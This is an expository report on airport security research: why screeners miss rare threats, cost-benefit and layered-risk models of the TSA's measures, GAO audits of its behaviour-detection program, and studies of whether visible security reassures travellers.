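Experiments support the idea that rarity changes the criterion but not sensitivity. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reprinted the abstract of a paper by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert on a simulated baggage search. When 98 percent of the bags contained a threat, the volunteers erred in the opposite direction and raised many more false alarms. Varying the share of threats shifted their criterion without changing their sensitivity. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both the criterion and a quitting threshold, which governs how long people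 look before they decide that nothing is there.

### Haste, looking and feedback

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) proposed that many of the misses came from pressing the wrong key out of habit, not from failing to see the target. People who have pressed the "nothing there" key hundreds of times in a row may press it once more and realize a moment too late that there was a tool.

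In one experiment, 20 young adults at Duke University searched 1,400 pictures for tools, which appeared in 50, 10 or 2 percent of them. Half of the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10, 19 and 31 percent of the tools as these became rarer, much like the volunteers in a 2005 experiment. Those with the key missed 4, 10 and 10 percent, and 94 percent of their corrections reversed a miss. The participants without the key also showed signs of noticing their mistakes, because they slowed down after missing a rare tool although nobody had told them about the miss.

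Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence doesn't influence errors when people can correct themselves is too strong. Misses still rose from 4 to 10 percent. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, a real difference of that size could fail the test. The drop from 31 to 10 percent is large, though, and suggests that hasty keypresses caused much of the effect in that task.

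Wolfe's group tested the haste explanation by giving people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. The volunteers slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that watching one's own speed is a second task, and that people may have just waited before they began to search. Wolfe's group also found that when the search was difficult, people still missed more targets if targets were rare, even with a chance to correct their answers. Eye-tracking studies support Wolfe's group. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that people look directly at fewer of the objects in a picture when targets are rare, and a chance to correct an answer doesn't help with an object they never looked at.

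The two explanations are compatible. In an easy search people see the target and answer too fast, and in a hard one they stop looking too early or dismiss what they see. Baggage screening is a hard search done quickly. Fleck and Mitroff cite an average of three to five seconds per bag and advise letting screeners run the belt back, though they call the link between their task and the airport "tenuous". Researchers still disagree about the details. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) argues that in displays that change over time, searchers need more evidence before they respond to an item, and don't give up sooner.

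Feedback may matter as much as rarity. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80 or 20 percent of displays. The 106 participants told after each answer whether they were right missed more Ts when Ts were rare. The 98 who got no feedback did not reliably miss more but raised more false alarms. Cox suggests that without feedback people suspect they are overlooking targets and become more willing to report one. Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next* found a similar pattern among 803 people who sorted pictures of skin marks into melanomas and moles, although the reversal without feedback was not statistically significant.

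These results don't fit easily with Fleck and Mitroff's, whose participants got no feedback and still missed the rare tools. Those participants may have missed them because the experimenters had told them how rare the tools would be. Airport officers also know that weapons are rare, and the feedback they get is lopsided. When officers flag a harmless bag, the search shows them that they were wrong, but when they wave through a bag with a gun in it, they normally hear nothing. If people learn from feedback, officers should learn to flag fewer bags.

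### Trained screeners and other professionals

Airport officers have more training than students who look for hammers for an hour, and more at stake. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, therefore tested 125 newly trained American officers on bag images in five blocks, some with many threats and some with few. Like the students, the officers detected threats better when threats were common, despite their training. They kept some of the improvement in the next block, when threats were rare again. But they had received good feedback in the block with many threats and little when threats were rare, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of rarity and feedback.

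*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a test under working conditions, in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists there missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the same cancers. Prevalence was not the only difference, since readers in a special session have fewer interruptions and may try harder. People who examine cervical smears also miss more when abnormal cells are rare. Their miss rate rose from 17 to 30 percent in Boston and, with different slides, from 27 to 42 percent in South Wales.

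The prevalence effect is common among experts but not universal. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiological study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy, and they point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. In another experiment, radiologists who expected more disease looked longer and at more places but were no more accurate. Screeners have only a few seconds per bag, so they have less protection against the effect than radiologists do.

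### Fake threats, bursts and other remedies

If screeners miss threats because they are rare, the obvious remedy is to show them more threats. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to report it like any other threat. The US authorities keep the insertion rate secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it is high enough to change screeners' criterion. Matching the laboratory's best condition would mean adding a fake to about half of all bags. Officers would take longer over each of those bags and would have to look at it again without the fake, in case the fake covered a real weapon.

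*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) tested a similar method in medicine, "catch trials", in which researchers insert images with a known target among the ordinary ones. Catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image. Double screening is a good alternative, so this result doesn't show that inserted targets are useless. But it suggests that an airport that can afford a second screener for each image may do as well by hiring one.

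Short bursts of frequent targets have worked better. In the 2007 experiments, Wolfe's group gave volunteers 1,000 bags without feedback, 2 percent of which contained a weapon, and inserted ten bursts of 40 bags each. Half of the bags in a burst contained a weapon, and the volunteers learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did as well in the rare stretches as in the bursts. If the gap was as large as in the earlier luggage experiment, the bursts closed about 26 percentage points, but they added 400 bags to every 1,000. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) counts seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower answers and two people searching together, and reports that only the bursts raised detection of rare targets. The bursts also raised false alarms, as signal detection theory predicts when people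 change their criterion.

This may also help explain San Francisco's good results in the covert tests of 2005–06. The head of the company there credited constant testing, which works much like a burst with feedback. If that is why the screeners did well, they should also have opened more harmless bags, but the published results don't include false alarms.

Other remedies have had smaller or less certain effects. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people detected rare targets better when these earned larger rewards than common ones, but prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. The feedback tested in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) did not help, which is disappointing because many misses happen when people never look at the target.

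Training can improve sensitivity, and so reduce misses without adding false alarms. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021) describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognize 14 kinds of harmless item and became better at simulated baggage screening, perhaps because an object that fits none of the familiar kinds stands out. This could help against a terrorist who builds something new. In an earlier experiment, people improved a good deal over five sessions of looking for knives in X-rayed bags, but did worse again when the knives had unfamiliar shapes. This may be one reason why FAA agents carrying standard test objects in the 1980s recorded fewer misses than later testers who hid improvised bombs.

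Some machines now search the X-ray image for explosives, without the boredom that affects human screeners, and draw a frame around anything suspicious. Modern systems for cabin baggage detect 75 to 90 percent of explosives and raise false alarms on 6 to 20 percent of harmless bags, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). These detection rates are higher than most of the human ones above, but they apply only to explosives.

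In some countries the screener then looks at the framed area and decides whether the alarm is real, which brings back the problem that bombs are rare. If a system catches 90 percent of bombs and flags 6 percent of harmless bags, an alarm makes a bomb 15 times more likely. But if, hypothetically, one bag in 100,000 contained a bomb, only about one alarm in 6,700 would be real, so an officer who overruled every alarm would almost always be right.

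Huegli and colleagues also tested professional screeners from an international airport and analyzed the results of 99 of them. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 bag images, with the help of a simulated system that caught 75 percent of the bombs. When the system framed a harmless spot in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere, screeners missed more knives, apparently because the frame drew their attention away. Students in an earlier experiment had missed most of the knives in such bags. The researchers suggest sending every bag that triggers an alarm straight to a physical search, or giving screeners clear instructions about what to do after an alarm. Searching every such bag prevents officers from overruling the machine, but with false alarms on 6 to 20 percent of bags, it requires more staff or a longer line.

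### How much this explains at the airport

The experiments explain at most part of the covert-test record. They tested people looking at images, while the 2015 failures also involved body scanners, procedures and pat-downs. The inspector general's 2015 tests, which had a 95 percent failure rate, examined the screening of passengers' bodies. Peltier and Becker cite that figure as the miss rate of baggage screeners, alongside a 30 percent miss rate for radiologists, as if the rarity of targets explained both. Volunteers searching X-rayed bags missed at most about half of the weapons, even when weapons were rare.

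The rarity of weapons might still affect pat-downs, though none of these experiments tested that. An officer who has resolved thousands of alarms and found a belt buckle every time has good reason to expect another buckle, and may stop searching early.

These experiments count against one common explanation of the 2015 result, that screeners who miss so much must be lazy or indifferent. The laboratory volunteers were rested and playing for points, and the radiologists knew that a patient could die if they missed something. Both groups still missed close to a third of the rare targets, and the game's players missed nearly three-quarters of the rarest ones. Attentive, well-meaning screeners could therefore miss most bombs, and urging them to be more vigilant would probably not help much. Wolfe's group got better results by changing how often people saw a target and whether they learned of their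 mistakes, which airport managers decide for screeners.

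## Program audits and cost estimates of whether screening prevents attacks

A checkpoint that misses most hidden weapons may still be worth having if it deters attackers, or if something else stops the ones who get past it. TSA officials have defended screening on both grounds. The evidence on their claims comes from cost estimates, government audits and a few studies of past attacks.

### Deterrence and layers

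The TSA counts about 20 layers of security, including passengers. ASIS International's *Terrorists Slip Past TSA's Scientifically Untested Behavioral Threat Detection Program* (2010) reports the agency's claim that together these layers make it extremely difficult for a terrorist to succeed. On this view, no single layer has to be very good, because a plotter must get past all of them without knowing which one will catch him.

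Kip Hawley, who ran the TSA from 2005 to 2009, put much weight on that uncertainty. In 2012 he argued that fixed lists of banned items and rigid routines help terrorists, who can plan around whatever they know in advance. He wanted officers to vary their checks. A plotter can learn from a trial run what to expect on the day of the attack, but he learns much less if the checks keep changing.

A mediocre defense might deter a plotter who has enough to lose from being caught. Suppose he gains V if the attack succeeds, loses C if the police catch him, and has a probability q of being caught. The attack is worth trying only if (1 − q) × V is greater than q × C, so he gives up once q exceeds V/(V + C). If capture is as bad for him as success is good, he gives up when the chance of capture is above 50 percent. If capture is four times as bad, perhaps because it would lead the police to the rest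 of his group, the threshold falls to 20 percent. But a lone attacker who expects to die anyway may hardly care about capture, so even good screening might not deter him.

### How the layers combine

In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) considered a terrorist organization that nothing has deterred, trying to bring down an airliner with a bomb that a passenger carries on board. They multiplied the attacker's chances of getting past each of 18 layers of security, which assumes that the layers fail independently. Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, have both long criticized counterterrorism spending.

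There is little data on how often most layers work, so they started from phrases and translated these into probabilities, with "probably not" becoming 25 percent. They gave the checkpoint a 30 percent chance of stopping the bomber, policing 25 percent, intelligence 15 percent and bomb-sniffing dogs 5 percent. They also counted two obstacles that the TSA doesn't provide, a 35 percent chance that the bomb is defective and a 50 percent chance that the aircraft survives the explosion. They took the second figure from bombings since 1960.

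With these figures, the bomber gets past everything on the ground about 31 percent of the time, and past the passengers, crew and any armed officers on board about 70 percent of the time. His chance of destroying the aircraft is therefore

0.305 × 0.698 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.069,

so about 93 percent of attempts fail. If the checkpoint caught only 5 percent of bombs, close to the leaked 2015 detection rate, about 91 percent would still fail. This supports the TSA's argument that one bad layer doesn't ruin the system. It also makes the checkpoint look less important, since about 90 percent of attempts would fail if it caught nothing at all.

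The checkpoint may contribute more than that. Stewart and Mueller point out that it is hard to build a bomb small enough to escape detection but powerful enough to do severe damage. Without a checkpoint, a bomber could bring a larger and more reliable device. The checkpoint may therefore cause some of the failures that the model attributes to bad bombs and strong aircraft.

Other connections between layers favor the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three layers each stop half of all attackers. If the layers work independently, 12.5 percent of attackers get through. But suppose half the attackers are careless and the other half are well prepared, and each layer stops 80 percent of the careless ones and 20 percent of the prepared ones. Each layer still stops half of all attackers, but 26 percent now get through all three, including 51 percent of the prepared ones. The third layer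 adds little against someone who has already passed two, because whatever got him past those will probably get him past the third.

Layers of airport security can also fail together. Intelligence, policing and the no-fly list all work best against people the authorities already suspect. When Stewart and Mueller assume that the bomber reaches the airport undetected, his chance of success rises from 6.9 to 12 percent. It is about the same if an airport employee hands him the bomb after the checkpoint, as happened in Somalia in 2016. Stewart and Mueller still think the layers are mostly independent, and they call the model robust because large changes in its inputs move the overall result by only a few percentage points. But halving the effectiveness of every layer on the ground lowers the share of failed attempts from 93 to 86 percent, so the attacker succeeds twice as often.

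Some layers are often absent. The model assumes that air marshals are on 20 percent of flights and have a 5 percent chance of stopping a detonation when present, so they stop 1 percent of bombs overall. Stewart and Mueller consider 5 percent of flights more realistic. Twenty independent layers that each stop 1 percent of attackers would together stop only 18 percent.

### Displacement and the evidence for deterrence

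Critics reply that deterrence may only displace attacks. Stewart and Mueller think the sensible response to airport security for terrorists is to give up on airliners, since the number of other possible targets is almost unlimited. Mueller collected 124 cases of planned Islamist terrorism in the United States since September 2001, and none targeted an airliner in the country. The TSA can cite this as evidence that its defenses deter terrorists. Critics can reply that the plotters chose other targets, so the country gained little, or that few of them ever wanted to attack an airliner.

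Screening that diverts an attacker to another target still has some benefit if the substitute attack does less damage. If bombing an airliner would cost society $25 billion and the substitute attack would cost $5 billion (the second figure is invented), the diversion saves $20 billion. It saves nothing if the substitute attack does just as much damage.

The TSA had no good way to show how much its measures deter attacks. In September 2017 GAO reported that the agency had data on the effectiveness of passenger prescreening, checkpoints, baggage screening and dogs, but none for behavior detection or air marshals. GAO recommended that the TSA look for ways to measure deterrence, starting with air marshals, and compare the costs and effectiveness of its measures, and DHS agreed. Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures* quotes GAO's warning that there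 may be a point at which more air marshals bring "diminishing returns in terms of deterrence".

Better evidence would have to come from attackers or from changes in screening. Captured plotters could say whether they had considered attacking an airliner and why they decided against it, though they may lie, and people who gave up early never get caught. Researchers could also compare attacks before and after screening became stricter. Attacks on aircraft should fall if screening deters attackers, but other attacks should rise at the same time if those attackers just switch targets. The United States has had too few recent attempts for such a comparison, but hijackings were once common enough to make one.

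In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied the effect of airport screening, using counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Screening prevented hijackings, and some terrorists switched methods. In 2005 the criminologists Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero separated hijackings by terrorists from the rest, many of which were by people who wanted ransom or a flight to Cuba. They found that some policies had reduced the ordinary hijackings but found no such effect on the terrorist ones, which were fewer, making an effect harder to detect. Neither study settles how today's checkpoints affect suicide bombers, who don't need to escape or negotiate.

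### Weighing the costs

If nobody can measure deterrence, one can still ask how many attacks a measure would have to stop to pay for itself. In Slate, Mueller and Stewart explain their method with a dangerous curve in a road. An analyst estimates how often accidents happen there, how much they cost, and how far a warning sign would reduce them, then multiplies the three and compares the result with the price of the sign. For aviation security the formula is

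benefit = probability of a successful attack without the measures × losses from the attack × reduction in risk.

Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even point, the number of attacks a year at which the measure just pays for itself. Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, applied this to body scanners, the machines whose alarms and follow-up searches the inspector general later tested. They expected the scanners to cost $1.2 billion a year by 2014, to reduce the risk by 5 to 10 percent, and to prevent losses of $2 billion to $50 billion per attack. With the midpoint of each range, the break-even rate is

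$1.2 billion ÷ ($26 billion × 0.075) = 0.62 attacks a year,

or roughly one every 19 months. Their own result, which allows for uncertainty in the inputs, is more than one attack every two years, all starting at US airports. To be 90 percent certain that the scanners were worth the money, one would have to expect between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year.

In their 2018 paper, Stewart and Mueller applied the formula to the other layers. They assumed a 15 percent chance each year of an undeterred bombing attempt, or about one every six or seven years, and losses of $25 billion if the attempt succeeded. Because the inputs are uncertain, they accepted any measure that returned at least 33 cents per dollar spent. Policing passed at 69 cents and dogs at 44 cents. The checkpoint, by far the most expensive layer at $3.5 billion a year, failed at 15 cents, as did air marshals at 2 cents. PreCheck passed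 easily because it saved money and let officers concentrate on passengers they knew less about.

The checkpoint's result depends heavily on the share of bombs it stops. Stewart and Mueller cite two estimates higher than their own 30 percent. Researchers Susan Martonosi and Arnold Barnett expected about 50 percent, and Kenneth Fletcher, a former TSA chief risk officer, estimated 75 to 85 percent. The table applies the same method to those estimates and to a rate close to the leaked 2015 result, with all other inputs unchanged.

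| Bombs the checkpoint stops | Basis | Bomber's chance of success | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Close to the leaked 2015 rate | 9.4% | 4 cents |
| 30% | Stewart and Mueller | 6.9% | 15 cents |
| 50% | Martonosi and Barnett | 5.0% | 23 cents |
| 80% | Middle of Fletcher's range | 2.0% | 35 cents |

The checkpoint would just pass Stewart and Mueller's test at Fletcher's rate and fail badly at the 2015 rate. Doubling the assumed losses or the number of attacks would double every figure in the last column. Their conclusion about air marshals, who fail the test by a wide margin, is therefore better supported than their conclusion about screening as a whole.

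The most serious objection to their method is that the formula needs the probability of an attack without any security measures, but they estimated it from two attempts in 16 years, by the shoe bomber and the underwear bomber, while security was in place. If screening had deterred nine plots for every one that went ahead, the rate without screening would be ten times higher. To account for deterrence, they weigh only half of each measure's cost against the benefit of stopping attacks and attribute the other half to deterrence. This split is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what deterrence is worth. At one undeterred attempt a year, the benefit of stopping attacks would roughly justify half the checkpoint's cost.

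Other choices favor the security measures. Both of those bombers boarded abroad, and nobody has tried to smuggle a bomb into an airliner's cabin in the US for more than 30 years, which suggests a rate of about 3 percent a year. The costs also leave out the time passengers spend in line. Stewart and Mueller value PreCheck's improvement to the passenger experience at up to $3 billion a year, nearly as much as the TSA spends on the checkpoints.

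### Behavior detection: a premise that auditors could test

One layer of the TSA's security relied on a claim that could be tested without a terrorist. In Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), officers watched people in line for signs of stress, fear or deception. The TSA first tried the program in 2003, drawing on methods used by the Israeli airline El Al, and began expanding it nationwide in fiscal year 2007. By 2010, about 3,000 officers were doing this work at 161 airports.

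The officers worked in pairs and had a list of 94 signs, each worth a number of points. They usually had less than 30 seconds to watch each passenger. Anyone who scored above a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If the score rose above a second threshold, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police.

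GAO found in a 2010 audit that the TSA had deployed the SPOT program nationwide without first establishing that the method worked. According to the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, there was no scientific consensus that it could. The TSA also lacked measures of what the program achieved. A trial at several New England airports had tested only whether officers could carry out the procedure, and the program's database let them record only eight behaviors per passenger. According to ASIS International, more than 2 billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports from 2004 to 2008, and officers picked out 152,000 of them. Police arrested 1,083, none for terrorism. At least 16 people later involved in terrorism cases had passed through airports where the program was operating, though they may not have been planning anything on those trips.

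Security Magazine's *Behavior Detection Program at Airports May Not Be Effective, Says GAO* reports that the TSA responded that behavior detection was "a vital layer in its aviation security strategy" and that leading researchers agreed. DHS had also commissioned a study, published in 2011, that compared passengers the officers chose with others they were supposed to pick at random. It concluded that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure.

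In 2013, GAO found several flaws in that study. It counted passengers as "high-risk" if they had a forged document or a serious prohibited item, or if the police arrested them, a much broader group than bombers. Officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers chosen for their behavior also started with enough points for a referral, while the random ones started with few or none, so the police were more likely to see, and arrest, the first group. At one airport, officers chose the random passengers by making up a number, such as seven, and stopping the seventh passenger. GAO also reanalyzed the data on 41 of the signs, while warning that the data were unreliable. It found that 18 were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure, and 20 were more common among low-risk ones.

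Most of the evidence against the program came from studies done outside airports. GAO reviewed four analyses that together covered more than 400 studies of lie detection, in which people recognized deception 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If an officer is right 54 percent of the time about liars and about honest people alike, a suspicion raises the odds that the passenger is lying by a factor of only 1.17 (0.54/0.46). In signal detection theory, this is a sensitivity of about 0.2, which means liars and honest passengers look almost the same to the officer. Police and others with professional training did no better than untrained people.

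GAO also cited a small study of a similar program in another country. Passengers chosen for their behavior were more likely to face further questioning than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behavior with people who matched them in physical appearance, and the researchers attributed most of the original gap to profiling. At the four US airports GAO visited, five of the 25 randomly selected officers it interviewed said they had seen colleagues select people for their race, national origin or appearance.

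The officers didn't apply the method consistently either. Over two years at 49 airports, some made no referrals while others averaged as many as 26 per 160 hours of work, and most of the variation that GAO could explain depended on which airport they worked at. The roughly 61,000 referrals in that period led to 365 arrests, or 0.6 percent. The TSA had spent about $900 million on the program since 2007.

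DHS reasonably objected that laboratory studies don't resemble an airport, where a terrorist has far more to lose than a student volunteer. GAO replied that the studies included high-stakes situations, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. DHS also said that SPOT only looked for stress and fear and sent people for a closer look, without trying to identify liars or terrorists. Yet SPOT's strategic plan said the program "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm". DHS argued that its layers of security were connected and that disrupting one might weaken the others, but GAO answered that nobody knew what behavior detection added to the rest.

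The audits showed that the TSA had no good evidence for the ability on which the program depended, though they didn't show that the officers never deterred anyone. Congress acted on this finding in 2015 by withholding $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported its evidence. The TSA shortened its list from 94 signs to 36 and sent GAO 178 sources to support them. According to GAO, 175 of the sources offered no valid evidence for any specific sign, and the other three supported eight of the 36. The TSA ended the separate program in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 positions and $196 million to ordinary checkpoint screening.

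### Lighters and shoes

The TSA has also dropped some of the rules that passengers noticed most, including a ban on cigarette lighters that took effect in 2005. Congress had pushed for the ban after Richard Reid tried to light the explosive in his shoe, but Reid had used matches, which passengers could still carry. By 2007 officers were collecting about 22,000 lighters a day. Hawley, who dismissed the ban as security theater, wanted them to spend that time looking for explosives instead. He could judge this rule without estimating deterrence, since a bomber without a lighter could use a match.

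Shoes are a harder case because a shoe can hide a bomb. In August 2006 the TSA began requiring nearly all passengers to take off their shoes, and it later exempted those in PreCheck. In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule for other passengers too. She said better screening technology and the other layers of security made the rule unnecessary, and that lines would move faster. Officers could still ask passengers to remove their shoes to check an alarm.

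If DHS dropped the shoe rule because the machines had improved, the rule may have been useful before then. But many European airports had let passengers keep their shoes on for years, and Stewart and Mueller had concluded in 2018 that removing them made essentially no difference to the overall risk. Their model has no separate figure for shoes, so that conclusion depends on their estimate for the whole checkpoint. A direct test would send testers with devices in their shoes through the same machines, with and without the rule, and compare the miss rates. DHS published no such comparison when it announced the change.

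## Studies of whether visible security reassures people

A visible security check might leave people feeling no safer, or remind them of a danger they had forgotten, though critics of security theater usually assume that such checks are reassuring.

### Schneier's partial defense

The best-known argument that security theater can be worthwhile is Schneier's own. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital that put a radio tag on every newborn's ankle, so that an alarm would sound if anyone carried the baby out of the ward. Kidnappers had taken about 233 babies in the United States in 22 years, or roughly one in every 375,000 born, while about one in 145 died in infancy. Abductions had fallen sharply, mostly because of education programs at hospitals. Schneier concluded that the tags were mainly a cheap way to calm mothers when a doctor took the baby away for a test.

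He made the same case for the seals on over-the-counter medicines, which manufacturers introduced after publicized poisonings in the 1980s. A poisoner can get a syringe through a seal, but the seals brought people's fear closer to the actual risk, which was minimal. He even thought that posting National Guard troops with empty guns in airports was "probably the right thing to do" because the public was jittery.

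His defense holds only if theater does not leave people feeling safer than they are. Suppose a mother believes that one baby in a thousand is stolen. A tag that persuades her the risk is tiny leaves her better informed, but one that persuades her nobody could take the baby may lead her to stop asking strangers in hospital uniforms who they are.

Schneier offered no evidence that the tags calmed anyone, and they might give a mother the idea that someone could steal her baby.

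### What passengers did when baggage screening began

If visible security reassures people, more of them should fly when it appears. Three Cornell University economists, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), tested this in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, using a sample of one in ten domestic airline tickets from 1999 to 2003. They studied two changes that followed September 11. The TSA took over the checkpoints from private companies during 2002, and Congress required all checked luggage to be screened by the end of that year. Before the attacks, airlines had screened only about 5 percent of checked bags. Under the new requirement, passengers at most airports had to take their bags to a screening area after checking in.

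Airports began screening bags on different dates, which allowed a comparison. New York's Kennedy airport started in the fourth quarter of 2002 and Atlanta did not, so the effect at Kennedy is

(change in passengers at Kennedy) − (change in passengers at Atlanta).

If traffic had fallen by 8 percent at Kennedy and 2 percent at Atlanta, the economists would attribute 6 percentage points of Kennedy's drop to the screening. This comparison removes the effects of anything that changed traffic equally at both airports, such as the economy or the season. To rule out other local causes, such as building work at one terminal, they also looked at passengers who were only changing planes at the airport, whose bags were not screened there.

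| Passengers | Change at all airports | Change at the 50 busiest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a trip | −6.3% | −9.5% |
| Starting a trip of under 500 miles | −11.6% | −15.7% |
| Changing planes | +4.6% (not significant) | +3.8% (not significant) |

The fall occurred only among passengers whose bags had to be screened, and it was largest on short trips, where driving is a realistic alternative. Neither ticket prices nor the number of flights changed enough to explain it. The TSA's takeover of the checkpoints had almost no effect on passenger numbers, although 59 percent of respondents in a 2004 poll publicized by a federal workers' union said they felt safer with government screeners.

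Inconvenience could account for the whole fall. Blalock and colleagues valued passengers' time at $25 an hour, which put the total cost of a typical one-way trip at $330, including the ticket. An extra half hour would raise that cost by 3.8 percent. Earlier research suggested that each 1 percent rise in cost reduces demand by at least 1.6 percent, so demand would fall by about 6 percent. But Blalock and colleagues had no measurement of the actual delay, and a 15-minute delay would explain only half the fall. A separate simulation, *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time*, also suggests that delay greatly reduces airlines' share of the market. On the routes it covered, airlines would have had about 32 percent of the market with two-hour inspections and 49 percent with ten-minute ones.

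These results count against the view that visible security encourages people to fly by reassuring them. Any reassurance was too weak to make up for the trouble of screening. However, the comparison would have missed any reassurance people across the country felt on hearing that the government would screen every bag, because that would have raised passenger numbers at Kennedy and Atlanta alike. The passengers changing planes come closest to a test of reassurance without the extra wait, since more of the bags on their next flight had been through a machine. Their numbers rose slightly, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 13 percent.

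Baggage screening was not pure theater either. But the study measures how people react to visible and inconvenient security, and passengers can seldom tell whether such security is theater.

### The 129 road deaths

The same paper contains an often-repeated estimate that baggage screening caused 129 deaths on the roads in the last quarter of 2002, because some people drove instead of flying. The calculation is

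3.2 million trips not taken × 2.7 flights per trip × 15 deaths per million flights not taken ≈ 129.

The figure of 129 depends on several doubtful assumptions. The 3.2 million trips are 6.3 percent of all trips in that quarter, which assumes that every airport screened bags throughout. But the paper's list of the 50 busiest airports gives January 1, 2003, as the assumed starting date for 33 of them, and none of the 33 could have started before November 19. The figure is therefore better read as an estimate for a full quarter with screening everywhere, and the real number for late 2002 was probably much lower.

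The rate of 15 deaths per million comes from the economists' separate research on the months after September 11. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009), the later published version, estimates 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that some people were avoiding flying at the time out of fear and others because of the hassle. Using the same rate for baggage screening assumes that people who dislike waiting switch to driving as often, and for trips as long, as people who are afraid to fly. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, business travelers put off by the wait telephoned instead of traveling, while frightened families drove across the country.

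Even if that is right, the uncertainty in the 6.3 percent figure alone means the quarterly toll could be from about 30 to 230 deaths. Blalock and colleagues called their estimate very rough. They also expected passengers to return as airports made screening quicker, so multiplying 129 by four to get a yearly toll, as some commentators have done, isn't justified. Still, it is quite plausible that some people died this way.

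### What travelers say

People often say that security has improved but not that they are less afraid. Gillespie's *Public Confident in Security of Airline Travel* describes a Gallup poll of 1,001 adults in February 2002, in which 80 percent thought airport security had improved a great deal or a fair amount since the September 11 attacks. Yet 44 percent said they would be very or somewhat afraid to fly the next day, compared with 43 percent in November. Frequent flyers, who saw the most of the new measures, were less impressed than others. The poll can't show how the first weeks of soldiers and searches affected people's fear, because those weeks were over by November.

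Passengers do not seem to miss visible measures when officials remove them. In October 2025, three months after the shoe rule ended, Ipsos surveyed Americans for the U.S. Travel Association, a travel industry group. According to Recommend's *Poll*, most approved of the change, 73 percent supported letting passengers leave laptops in their bags, and 91 percent said they felt safe when traveling. The survey gives no sign that many people needed the shoe rule to feel safe, but without a matching figure from before July, it can't show whether their sense of safety changed.

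The newest polls show broad support for airport security but less agreement that the country has become safer. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll finds Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign threats* (2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,167 people from late August 2026, in which about 71 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans thought the stricter airport security since 2001 had been worth the disruption. Ipsos' *Americans believe the 9/11 attacks had major impact across the world* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,013 adults from the same month, in which 32 percent thought the country was safer from foreign terrorists than before the 9/11 attacks, 36 percent thought it was about as safe, and 29 percent thought it was less safe.

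Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since the 1990s how worried they are that they or a relative will become a victim of terrorism. In August 2026, 37 percent were very or somewhat worried, compared with 35 percent in late November 2001 and 24 percent in April 2000. The question covers all terrorism, not just attacks on aircraft, so the results are weak evidence about checkpoints. But after a quarter century of highly visible security, Americans are no less worried about terrorism than they were ten weeks after the September 11 attacks.

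Inconvenience still strongly influences whether people fly. In March 2026, during a shortage of TSA staff, Ipsos (2026) found that 54 percent of 1,021 adults were likely to avoid booking flights because of the situation at airports, compared with 34 percent of the 163 who had flown in the previous two months. The government had sent immigration agents to help at some airports, which 58 percent of respondents opposed. Ipsos didn't ask whether the agents made anyone feel safer.

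### Police, fences and cameras

Researchers have studied the effect of visible security on people's feelings more directly in city streets than in airports. The social psychologist Evelien van de Veer questioned 209 passers-by in three fairly safe neighborhoods of Amsterdam while police were visibly on duty. According to Resource's *Blue uniforms not reassuring everywhere*, women felt no safer than they did without the police, and men felt less safe. Van de Veer thought people who see police assume something is wrong. But police did reassure people in areas that already looked threatening.

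In a larger experiment, Amsterdam put extra police into one neighborhood. *Blue on the street*, by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, reports that residents' sense of safety and their trust in the police both declined compared with a control group. But only 8 percent of residents had noticed the extra police, so seeing them can hardly explain the decline.

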